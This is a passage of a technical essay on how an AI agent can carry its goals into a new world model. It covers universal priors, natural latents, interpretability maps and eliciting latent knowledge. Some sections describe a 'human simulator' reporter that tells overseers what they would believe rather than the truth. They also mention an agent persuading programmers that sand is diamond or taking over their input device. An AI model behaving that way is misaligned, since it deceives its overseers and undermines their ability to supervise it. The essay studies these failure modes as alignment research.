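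Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that agreeing on a natural machine amounts to agreeing on a natural way of encoding things. That may seem easier, but they concede that the core problem remains. Sterkenburg recounts that Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but eventually accepted the choice of machine as a subjective part of the method.

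Sterkenburg compares this with the inductive logic of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which the user chooses a number λ. Like the sceptic and the optimist, users with different values of λ come to agree about a coin after enough tosses. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought the freedom to choose λ was hardly a failure of Carnap's programme if experience outweighed the differences. I think Jeffrey was right about coins, but his defence doesn't work for the choice between prediction-equivalent bridges.

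### The search for a canonical machine

Müller tried to derive weights for the machines from how they imitate one another, on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. W behaves like U after a single bit, but U needs at least 59 bits to behave like W.

Suppose we feed a universal machine random bits one at a time. Each bit changes how the machine will respond to the rest of its input, in effect turning it into another machine. For example, W becomes U after reading a 1. If both values of the next bit lead to a universal machine, we choose each with probability one half, and if only one does, we always choose that one. This gives a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a definite long-run share of its time at each machine, we could use those shares as natural weights, and we would expect a machine like W to have a very small weight.

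Müller proved that no such shares exist. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The walk therefore moves to the next machine in the chain with probability 1/2 from M₁, 3/4 from M₂, 7/8 from M₃, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least roughly a 29% chance of never returning, and a walk that may never return doesn't settle into long-run shares.

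Long-run shares exist for some smaller collections of machines. In Müller's example, a fixed string resets every machine in the collection to the same universal machine. But someone has to choose the string and the machine. Müller also proved that no collection of this kind is uniquely natural, because renaming the outputs of all its machines always produces another that works equally well.

Müller explains the renaming with a box of gas. One physicist records the particles' positions before their velocities, and another records the velocities first. A simple program translates between the two formats, but the same state of the gas can have a different complexity in each, and neither format is more correct. Bridges have the same problem, because a program for a bridge has to use some code to refer to the states of both models. In de Blanc's corridor, numbering the cells from the right instead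 of the left reversed the ranking of two bridges.

Müller concludes from this that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. The theorems cover only one method, and the general conclusion rests on the argument about renaming. I find that argument convincing for bridges, at least if description length is supposed to be the only criterion for choosing between them.

Müller shows that if a collection has long-run shares and renaming its outputs leaves the collection as a whole unchanged, then any two strings that the renaming exchanges get the same probability. For instance, if the renaming swaps zeros and ones, 10111 and 01000 are equally probable. So if reversing the direction of counting leaves the collection unchanged, the left and right bridges in the corridor get equal weight, as their symmetry seems to require. We can't insist that every possible renaming leave the collection unchanged,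 because infinitely many strings would then have the same probability, which could only be zero. The result also doesn't help with carbon-14, because the inclusive and exclusive bridges aren't mirror images of each other.

### Averaging over machines

If no machine is best, we might average over many. With a weight μ(U) for each machine U, the averaged probability of a string x is

P(x) = Σ μ(U) · P_U(x), summed over the machines.

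Müller hoped to use the long-run shares as these weights. Without them, we have to choose the weights ourselves.

For two machines, it is easy to see that averaging doesn't avoid the choice of a machine. Let A be a machine that reads one bit, runs the rest of its input on U if the bit is 0, and runs it on V if the bit is 1. Every program for U or V becomes one bit longer, so its probability is halved, and

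P_A(x) = ½ · P_U(x) + ½ · P_V(x).

The equal average of the two priors is therefore the prior of a third universal machine. On A, the inclusive reading of carbon takes 42 bits and the exclusive reading takes 43, so an agent that chooses the shortest bridge adopts the inclusive one. If we redesign A so that it must read three bits before it switches to U, the inclusive reading takes 44 bits and the exclusive reading still takes 43, so the agent adopts the exclusive one.

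Even if we weight U and V equally, the favoured bridge can depend on how we combine them. If we count only the shortest program for each bridge on each machine, the prior of A favours the inclusive bridge by 17 to 12, a probability of 0.59. If we instead average the final probabilities of the two earlier agents, 0.8 for the one using U and 0.11 for the one using V, the inclusive bridge gets 0.46, so the other bridge is ahead. The methods differ because the first gives more influence to the machine with the shorter programs for these bridges.

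A representation theorem in Sterkenburg's chapter extends the point to averages over many machines. It concerns the priors that we get by feeding random bits to universal machines of Solomonoff's type. These are exactly the mixtures of all semi-computable hypotheses (those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below) with positive, computable weights. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing a set of weights. If machine U gives hypothesis i the weight w_U(i), the average gives it

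w(i) = Σ μ(U) · w_U(i).

If a program can compute these new weights, the average is also the universal prior of some machine. Averaging therefore replaces the arbitrary choice of U with an arbitrary choice of μ, and averaging over several versions of μ would only introduce another arbitrary choice.

The theorem also weakens the case for using description length at all. We get the same class of priors if the random input comes from a biased coin. If the coin produces a 1 with probability 0.9, the program 1111 has probability of about 0.66 and the program 0000 has probability 0.0001, although both are four bits long. Short programs no longer have a special status, but the priors predict just as reliably. Sterkenburg argues that their reliability comes from dominance, the property behind Solomonoff's bound, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds.

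For bridges, this is a serious problem, because simplicity was supposed to decide alone between those that fit equally well.

Sterkenburg allows that someone may find a good argument for a particular machine. But the theory justifies all universal priors equally, so the argument would have to come from outside it, and Sterkenburg suspects it would look much like an argument for a particular inductive bias. In the carbon-14 case, that bias is a view about what the agent ought to count as diamond. Stating and defending that view directly would be clearer than leaving it to the choice of a programming language.

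### When an agent avoids the evidence

A bad machine can also have a lasting influence when relevant evidence exists. Leike and Hutter construct universal priors for AIXI that put nearly all their weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it, so it never makes the single deviation that could refute this hypothesis. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can alleviate the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while as if a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs were true. Exploration can't decide between prediction-equivalent bridges, because no evidence distinguishes them.

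## When does the structure of the world fix the bridge without a simplicity rule?

An agent needs a simplicity rule only if several bridges pass every other test. Wentworth and Lorell found conditions under which only one does. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. If Alice has the old world model and Bob has the new one, that function is a bridge.

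### Mediators and redundant variables

Divide what the agents can observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂. For example, take a box of gas at equilibrium, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of it. The temperature of the gas has two useful properties:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Measuring one chunk helps to predict the other only because it reveals the temperature.
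- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk.

A latent with both properties is a natural latent. Many variables have only one. A complete list of the molecules in the first chunk is a mediator, but nobody could work it out from the second chunk. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees is redundant, but it isn't a mediator, because finding one chunk at 90 degrees would still change our forecast for the other.

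The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and let Λ′ be redundant.

1. Fix a value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Λ′.
3. Independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. If Λ′ could still be "hot" or "cold" with equal probability, the two chunks would give different readings half the time.
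4. Each value of Λ therefore goes with a single value of Λ′, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ.

If both latents are natural, the theorem applies in both directions, so each latent determines the other. They may have different labels, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, but they contain the same information.

Alice gets her guarantee if her latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator. Bob's latent may contain much extra detail, because the theorem requires only that Alice's be recoverable from it.

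Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that without further constraints only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob may use X₁ as his latent, because it trivially makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob may equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. As a commenter on their post points out, this argument requires the guarantee to hold for every possible Bob. A latent that isn't natural may still translate into a particular Bob's model.

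### Two batches of coin tosses

Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy, where the uncertainty about a fair coin toss is 1 bit. In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she repeats this with another 1,000 tosses.

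The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. Given only the second batch, the uncertainty about the first batch's median is 0.058 bits on average. The approximate form of the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still small.

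Almost all the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. A thousand tosses reveal the bias to within roughly 0.03, which leaves the median in doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. Those biases account for 6% of the coins, and each of these coins has up to 1 bit of uncertainty.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't make the batches independent. A first batch with 900 heads would have the same median as one with 510, but would justify a very different forecast for the second batch. The bias is closer to being a natural latent, since it makes the batches independent and each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

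### A goal defined on a natural latent

Suppose an agent has to keep a tank of gas at 20 degrees. Its old model treats heat as a fluid, and its new one contains only moving molecules. In the old model, the temperature can be read from either of two chunks of the gas. The new model has some latent given which the chunks are independent, perhaps the average energy of the molecules along with many other details. By the theorem, each value of this latent corresponds to exactly one temperature, the one either chunk would show. The table matching latent values to temperatures is the bridge φ.

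The joint distribution of the latent and the observations determines the table, without any use of description length. Agents that measure description length in different languages therefore get the same table if they accept the same distribution. Data do help here, because the agent can learn the distribution from them.

This is consistent with the earlier result that data never change the odds between prediction-equivalent bridges. The theorem breaks the tie by also requiring the translated temperature to match the reading from each chunk. A bridge that swapped hot and cold would fail this requirement. So would a bridge that swapped them only from 2100, provided X₁ and X₂ include readings from after 2100. The agent hasn't taken those readings yet, but its model already gives them probabilities.

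### Where the guarantee runs out

Some distributions have no exact natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single bits that agree 90% of the time. The only quantity we can compute with certainty from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is a constant, and knowing a constant doesn't make the bits independent. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts obey some exact constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given that shared value. Grouping observations can give us an approximate natural latent. We learn little about a die's bias from one roll but a lot from 500, so the bias is nearly a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls.

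The die also shows why Alice and Bob must divide the observations in the same way. Different divisions have different natural latents, so there may be very many latents. Adragna objects that "dog" is a natural latent of a collection of dogs, but every subset, such as the grey dogs with three legs, also has its own shared properties. Twenty dogs have over a million subsets. The theorem guarantees a translation for whichever natural latent the goal refers to, but it doesn't determine which one an agent will learn. We could favour concepts that apply across more of the world, but we would then have to defend that selection rule too.

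Agreement on predictions is a demanding condition too, because agents usually replace a world model after it has made wrong predictions. But Alice and Bob only need to agree about X₁ and X₂, not about other observations. In the carbon case, the old and new models disagree about radioactive decay but agree about most of chemistry, so the theorem can apply to that part of chemistry.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* raises the problem that agents whose predictions are only approximately the same may need different latents. For example, suppose Alice regards two files of a billion random bits each as independent, while Bob gives a probability of one in a million to the second being a copy of the first. They will almost certainly never see anything that favours one view over the other. Alice needs no latent to connect the files. In Bob's model the files share about 1,000 bits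 of information on average, so he needs a latent that records the contents of any copy. Agents whose opinions are merging are in a similar position, since their forecasts may still differ slightly after any finite amount of data.

*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent stays approximately natural however we change the weights in a mixture of models, it is approximately natural in each of the models. This offers a partial remedy because changing the reference machine changes the weights in a universal prior, and a goal defined on such a robust latent would be much less affected by that change.

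Finally, a goal may concern something recorded in only one place, such as the wording of a sealed letter that nobody has copied. Let X₁ be the inside of the envelope and X₂ everything outside it. Bob may use X₂ as his latent, and nobody can recover the wording from X₂. Some things people care about, such as a memory that someone never mentions, are probably also recorded in only one place.

### Do learned models converge?

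Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents when they exist. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system with limited capacity. It also contains everything that all the parts share, which helps a system cope with missing inputs. As evidence that neural networks converge, they cite Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that networks approach a common representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, even if one learns from images and another from text. Later tests of this proposal, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, support a weaker claim.

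*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiment on a larger scale. The original uses 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, it lists the ten images that an image model represents most similarly, then does the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. One pair of models scored 0.135, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. When the lists were drawn from 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

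The small collection had hidden the disagreement because it offered few close matches. With millions of options, an image model may match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. The score stayed stable when the lists grew with the collection, so that each covered 1% of it. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In a further test on labelled photographs, agreement between image and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between image models on a measure dominated by coarse structure, but only 51–58% on a measure of the full ordering of similarities. Longer captions stopped helping after 100 to 250 words.

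Huh and colleagues had also reported that better language models agree more with image models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this trend was an artefact of size. Wider networks get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated the similarity expected by chance by shuffling which captions went with which images, then corrected for it. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by lists of nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues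 reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test, so the remaining agreement may also concern broad categories.

Some researchers remain more confident that representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. The dispute is partly about definitions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflicting findings to different criteria for alignment.

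Models can also resemble each other for reasons other than learning about the same world. In *Convergence Without Understanding (2026)*, untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. Shared architecture may therefore explain some of the resemblance. The trained models converged mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision.

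This evidence is encouraging for bridges in ordinary cases, because if independently trained models form similar broad categories, an old model's concept of diamond probably has a recognisable counterpart in a new model. The evidence is weaker for fine distinctions within a category, where rival bridges usually differ. It also comes mostly from models of images and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models (2026)* describes convergence among models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored. Resemblance between two representations also doesn't establish what either is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* argues.

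### Many maps can pass the same test

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their answers, face a problem similar to the bridge problem. They look for a map from a network's internal states to the steps of a simple algorithm. To test a map, they run the network on two inputs and copy the part of its state that supposedly holds some variable from one run into the other. The map passes if the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

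Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the successful maps in a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 maps that passed perfectly. They also searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

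Simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. The number of explanations fell as they trained networks on more tasks at once, up to four, so additional requirements can narrow the choice. Their networks were tiny, so the counts may not carry over to large models.

The test loses its value if there is no limit on the map's complexity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such as that the network's internal states preserve all the information in the input, any algorithm can then match any network that solves the same task. The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. However, they did find maps that scored 100% on language models with random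 weights, which couldn't do the task. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. A simplicity rule for bridges faces the same difficulty.

Even if we allow only linear maps, they can still mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They trained a linear map to find a rule by which the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, and there is no reason for a competent language model to use one, but the map passed the test anyway. It had connected a direction in the network's state that separates "man" from "woman" to an unrelated direction that changes the verb.

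A second experiment tested a more plausible variable, the 1 that we carry when we add 27 and 64. Replacing it with the 0 from a sum without a carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, and with the right linear map it usually did. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Addition apparently hardly depended on those dimensions, although networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

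These results show that a bridge can reproduce the old model's behaviour and still attach an old concept to the wrong feature of the new model. They don't contradict the theorem about natural latents, because the tests don't require that we can recover the variable from separate parts of the world.

### Edge cases after a successful match

Matching a concept correctly may still leave its boundary undetermined. For example, "carbon" could include or exclude carbon-14, which makes up about one in a trillion carbon atoms in living things. If we know how one reading classifies a carbon atom from a living thing, our remaining uncertainty about the other is about forty trillionths of a bit. An approximate theorem treats two variables this close as practically the same. But its error is an average over the atoms the agent expects to meet, and a diamond maker can change that average. If it can make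 carbon-14 easily, or finds a large stock of it, the two readings differ on most of its output.

Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the classification of edge cases. The formal part is how to redefine carbon in nuclear terms if carbon-12 were the only isotope. Natural latents could plausibly solve this part, because the chemistry of ordinary carbon is the same in many separate samples. They would not settle whether carbon-14's extra neutrons matter.

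The chimpanzee is a similar case. It has a smaller frontal cortex than a person, and it can plan and feel empathy, but it has no recursive language (language that nests phrases inside one another). Even if a new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities matches typical people perfectly, that doesn't determine whether it includes the chimpanzee.

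## Can later evidence reach the bridge, and how should an agent act until it does?

Chemists kept using the word "carbon" after they discovered isotopes, and worked out over time how it applied to the new cases. Similarly, an agent could keep learning what "diamond" means in its goal, the way it learns everything else, instead of choosing one bridge when it adopts a new world model.

This is the objection from the comments beneath the Arbital article. One comment adds that relearning may not be a separate step. For example, the agent's beliefs about who is a programmer would probably adjust automatically with its beliefs about physics, and even help it revise its physics. A follow-up comment six months later still calls this a serious concern and notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have independently had the same response.

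Given this objection, the agent doesn't have to choose a bridge once and for all, but to learn, it still needs evidence about which bridge to use. Studying carbon-14 atoms doesn't provide that evidence, though listening to what people say about carbon-14 might.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent shows a judge a lump of carbon-14 and asks whether it is carbon, and the judge gives the right answer 80% of the time. The judge then says yes with probability 0.8 if the inclusive bridge is right and 0.2 if the exclusive one is. A yes multiplies the odds in favour of the inclusive bridge by 4, which is 2 bits of evidence, and a no divides them by 4. The average evidence for the right bridge is

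0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits per answer,

so about 33 answers offset a gap of 40 bits. For a judge who is right with probability r, the average is (2r − 1) · log₂(r/(1 − r)). At 60% accuracy an answer is worth only 0.12 bits and the agent needs about 340 of them, while at 99% it needs six or seven.

The gap in the carbon example is much smaller. The inclusive bridge leads by 2 bits on machine U and trails by 3 on machine V. Once the judge has said yes two more times than no, both agents favour the inclusive bridge, by 64 to 1 on U and by 2 to 1 on V. Evidence of this kind removes the influence of the choice of machine, just as it does in sequence prediction.

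Answers about states where the bridges agree don't help an agent choose between them. Both bridges classify an ordinary diamond as diamond, so even a million answers about ordinary diamonds wouldn't change the odds. Random sampling is hardly better. Only about one in a trillion carbon atoms in living things is carbon-14, so an agent that asked about atoms drawn at random from a forest would need about 33 trillion questions to get 33 useful answers. The agent has to compare its candidate bridges, find a state on which they disagree, and ask about that state.

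The answers must also be independent. If the judge has one fixed opinion about carbon-14 that is right with probability 0.8, the first answer provides 1.2 bits on average, and asking again provides no more. To collect 40 bits, the agent would have to ask many judges whose mistakes are independent.

Questions have an advantage over experiments because a judge can answer them before the situation they describe arises. A judge can say today that carbon will still be carbon in 2101. That answer counts against the bridge that expires in 2100, although no physical measurement before that year could.

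More complicated values require more varied questions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes each course of action by the strengths of its features, and considers a person who understands only some courses of action. The ambiguity vanishes if those courses of action vary enough in their features. For example, suppose the value of a lump is a weighted sum of the amounts of carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14 in it. Judgements about three suitably different mixtures determine all three weights, but judgements about mixtures without carbon-14 can't determine its weight, however many there are.

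### Does a label describe the world or the judge?

An answer is also a physical event. An agent with a good enough model of the judge's brain could predict it from nuclear physics alone, without any bridge. The answer would then have the same probability under every bridge, so it wouldn't change the odds between them. It counts as evidence only if the designers build in the assumption that the judge's answers agree with the right bridge, say, 80% of the time. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann concluded an agent needs.

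*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how training on labels can go wrong without it. In its scenario, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, and a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences would tamper with the camera, so the forecast would look fine even though the predictor's internal states reflect the tampering. The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads those internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for people to label with confidence.

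Two very different reporters fit those labels perfectly:

- The **direct translator** maps the predictor's variables to the person's. The person's model may record only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or abroad, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The translator finds the diamond's position and looks up which of the three places contains it. This map is a bridge in the sense of φ.
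- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

They disagree only when something would fool the person, and the training set contains no such cases, so the labels don't favour either one. If a few such cases are included, their labels favour the simulator. Suppose that in 1% of cases the judge is predictably fooled and gives the wrong answer 80% of the time. Each label from these cases gives an average of 1.2 bits of evidence for the simulator, or about 12 bits per thousand training labels.

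Simplicity may favour the simulator too. A commenter on Flint and co-authors' *Implications of automated ontology identification* points out that a strict simplicity requirement could rule out the direct translator, because the translator may have to work from a very large and sophisticated predictor. The simulator needs a model of a person, which doesn't get longer as the predictor improves.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of this worry. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in the distribution of its inputs. Suppose an evaluator judges every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. If the training method doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.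 If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.

The first theorem doesn't rule out a method that prefers honest agents on other grounds, for instance by inspecting their internal states. But the designers would have to supply that preference, since the feedback doesn't. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even without a change of ontology. They leave open what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

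Some methods try to do without the judge, such as the one in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which uses no human labels. On a task where language models outdo people, it reached 80% accuracy, as high as training on correct labels, compared with about 60% for people. It failed on a task designed to defeat it, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model's general idea of a good poem does not include one person's fondness for the sun, and its general knowledge may likewise not include what a particular programmer would decide about carbon-14.

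*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods, and methods that train on easy labelled examples, on less convenient data. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods had found the feature that was most salient to the model. Another test mixed solutions to maths problems with normative political claims. A good method would be confident only about the maths, but all of them were about as confident about the politics. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which date from 2024, so current models may do better. An agent with the same fault would be as sure about carbon-14 as about ordinary diamonds.

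*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the simulator instead of avoiding it. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality and conditions the model on that quality, in the hope that the deployed model will draw on its idea of an ideal evaluator. If this works, labels would represent what a perfectly informed judge would say.

For the vault, this would be a great improvement, because the judge is only missing a fact. For edge cases such as carbon-14, where the facts still leave a decision to make, what a well-informed person would say may be the best available standard, so learning to simulate that person isn't obviously wrong. It becomes wrong when something fools the person about the physical facts.

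### How far can a finite set of labels reach?

Flint and co-authors ask what would follow if learning from labels worked reliably. They imagine an automated ontology identifier, a method that takes correct answers to a yes-or-no question on an "easy set" of cases that people can judge perfectly, and produces a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to answer yes when the true answer is no, and to answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

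One can add the newly answered cases to the easy set, train another predictor and reporter on the larger set, and repeat. No reporter gives a false yes, so all of them together don't either. If one can always find a predictor whose internal computations permit another step, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly. Flint and co-authors didn't prove that it reaches that point.

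Flint and co-authors find even the possibility suspicious, because extending a concept to new cases seems to require knowledge of values that the labels don't contain. Their example is a surgical plan that would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would be in order, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, and moving or rotating the dog would do no harm, so a system that knows how far to extend "healthy" must know what people want for their dogs. It isn't clear how a finite set of answers to factual questions could supply that knowledge, though they found no formal contradiction.

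Some commenters thought that the argument assumed what it presented as mysterious. They said it presupposes a true answer in every case, which already amounts to a complete set of labels. Others replied that a reporter doesn't need to answer everything. It could call a diamond that someone had taken apart and reassembled "ambiguous", and a planner could look for plans that keep the diamond safe beyond doubt. Flint and co-authors had anticipated this reply and argued that knowing when to stop also requires knowing people's values. One comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* points out that people pick up each other's concepts from a few examples and can also tell when someone has understood, though they don't do so by treating the other person as a black box.

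Knowing when to stop may be easier than Flint and co-authors suggest if the agent has an explicit list of candidate bridges. A case is ambiguous if bridges that fit all the labels give different answers for it, and the agent can check this without knowing anyone's values. But the list must be limited. If it contains every computable bridge, every unlabelled case is ambiguous, and the agent can never answer anything new.

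A limit on bridge length restores some of the reference machine's influence, but with milder effects. Suppose the agent keeps all bridges of up to 50 bits. On U, the list contains both readings of carbon but not the 60-bit bridge that expires in 2100. On W, the machine built to favour that bridge, the list contains all three. An agent using W would therefore be unsure whether diamonds still matter after 2100, and would ask an unnecessary question. Under the shortest-bridge rule, it would have lost the goal. The greater danger is a limit so low that it excludes the right bridge.

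### Finding the people to ask

An agent that asks its programmers must be able to find them in its new model. Arbital describes an agent whose instructions say programmers are made of carbon atoms, but who can find only quantum fields. The agent then faces the bridge problem again when it tries to work out what "programmer" refers to.

Designers could define the programmers as whoever sends messages through one particular webcam or keyboard. That avoids the need for a bridge, but they couldn't give the agent a new device, and anyone who took over the old one, including the agent, could supply the answers. A more general definition lets the agent change its equipment, but it has to still identify the programmers after the agent's ontology changes.

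This second bridge problem is probably easier than the first, because the agent only has to recognise a few people in ordinary circumstances, where sensible bridges tend to agree. Rival readings of "programmer" might still disagree about a sleeping programmer or a copy of one running on a computer. Arbital suggests that programmers could handle many changes themselves if they can read the updates fast enough, or if most updates leave certain levels of the model intact.

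But somebody has to notice the change, and Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* page warns that changes of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong. They may also start earlier than the carbon story suggests, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

The agent may also have a reason to influence the answers. If its goal is to produce whatever the programmers will call diamond, it could try to persuade them that sand is diamond. Arbital therefore proposes that the agent treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its actions can't change. Later answers would then be evidence about what the programmers meant when they wrote the goal. This works well for ordinary diamonds, but the programmers had nothing in mind about carbon-14. The agent therefore has to estimate what they would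 have decided, and how it asks the question could affect the answer.

### Acting before the answers arrive

An agent must make some decisions before it can get 33 answers, and nobody can give an answer for some ties. For example, a museum's agent has an old model that contains ships as basic objects, and its goal is to preserve one of them. Its new model contains only planks. Over the years, restorers have replaced every plank, and a collector has built a second ship from the discarded originals. Bridge φ maps the restored ship to the ship in the old model, while bridge ψ maps the rebuilt ship to it. The agent can spend its budget on the restored ship (A), on the rebuilt ship (B), or on keeping both in fairly good condition (C).

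| Option | Value under φ | Value under ψ | Average with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Average with weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Average with equal weights | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An agent that commits to the shortest bridge chooses A or B and never C, because it ignores the other bridge. The rule takes little computation, and it makes sense when the candidate bridges lead to nearly the same actions. But here the value of the result under φ drops from 10 to 0 if a different programming language makes ψ one bit shorter.

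Weighing the bridges allows for such close calls only when they are very close. A beats C as soon as φ has a weight above 0.7, and under a universal prior a lead of 1.3 bits is enough for that. In the carbon example, φ has a weight of 0.8 under U and 0.11 under V, so the agent using U would choose A and the agent using V would choose B, as they would if each had committed to its shortest bridge. Averaging over machines doesn't help unless someone can justify the weights given to the machines.

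The averages make sense, because both bridges feed into the same utility function and so share a scale. But a bridge can dominate them if it implies much more of what the agent values. A bridge with a weight of one in a thousand will usually determine the choice if it multiplies the stakes by a million. If utility has no upper limit, long bridges may dominate in general, because a program of L bits can describe quantities far larger than 2^L, which more than cancels its weight of 2^(−L). Arbital recommends that the agent ask rather than optimise a probabilistic mixture of the candidates, especially when the candidates call for different strategies.

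A cautious agent chooses what is acceptable under every bridge. If it maximises the worst case, it picks C without needing any weights, so the reference machine has no influence once the list of bridges is settled. C scores 3 points less than the best option under the right bridge. The rule can also be too cautious. If C scored only 1 under each bridge, the agent would still prefer it to A and B, although tossing a coin between A and B has an expected score of 5 under both bridges. A single bridge can also rule out an option. If the list includes a bridge and its exact opposite, any gain under one is a loss under the other, and the agent can do little except leave things as they are.

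Postponing irreversible acts keeps the agent's options open while it asks. With equal weights, the agent can expect 7 points if it acts now and 10 if it first gets a fully reliable answer, so it should be willing to give up as many as 3 points to wait for that answer. A single answer from the judge who is right 80% of the time raises the expected value to 8. But delay can also have irreversible effects, because planks rot and carbon-14 decays. If no possible observation or answer depends on the bridge, the agent gains nothing by waiting and may wait forever.

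An agent that trusts its prior weights will also wait too little. With a weight of 0.9 on φ, it expects 9 points from A, and one answer from the same judge raises this to only about 9.02. With a lead of 40 bits, even a perfectly reliable answer would be worth about a hundred-billionth of a point. The 33 answers that could change the agent's mind are available, but it won't give up any noticeable number of points to get them, because confidence that came from a programming language makes it expect them to confirm what it already believes. Designers who want the agent to ask should therefore require it to, or give the tied bridges similar weights, instead of relying on its own estimate of what the answers are worth.

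### When there is nothing left to discover

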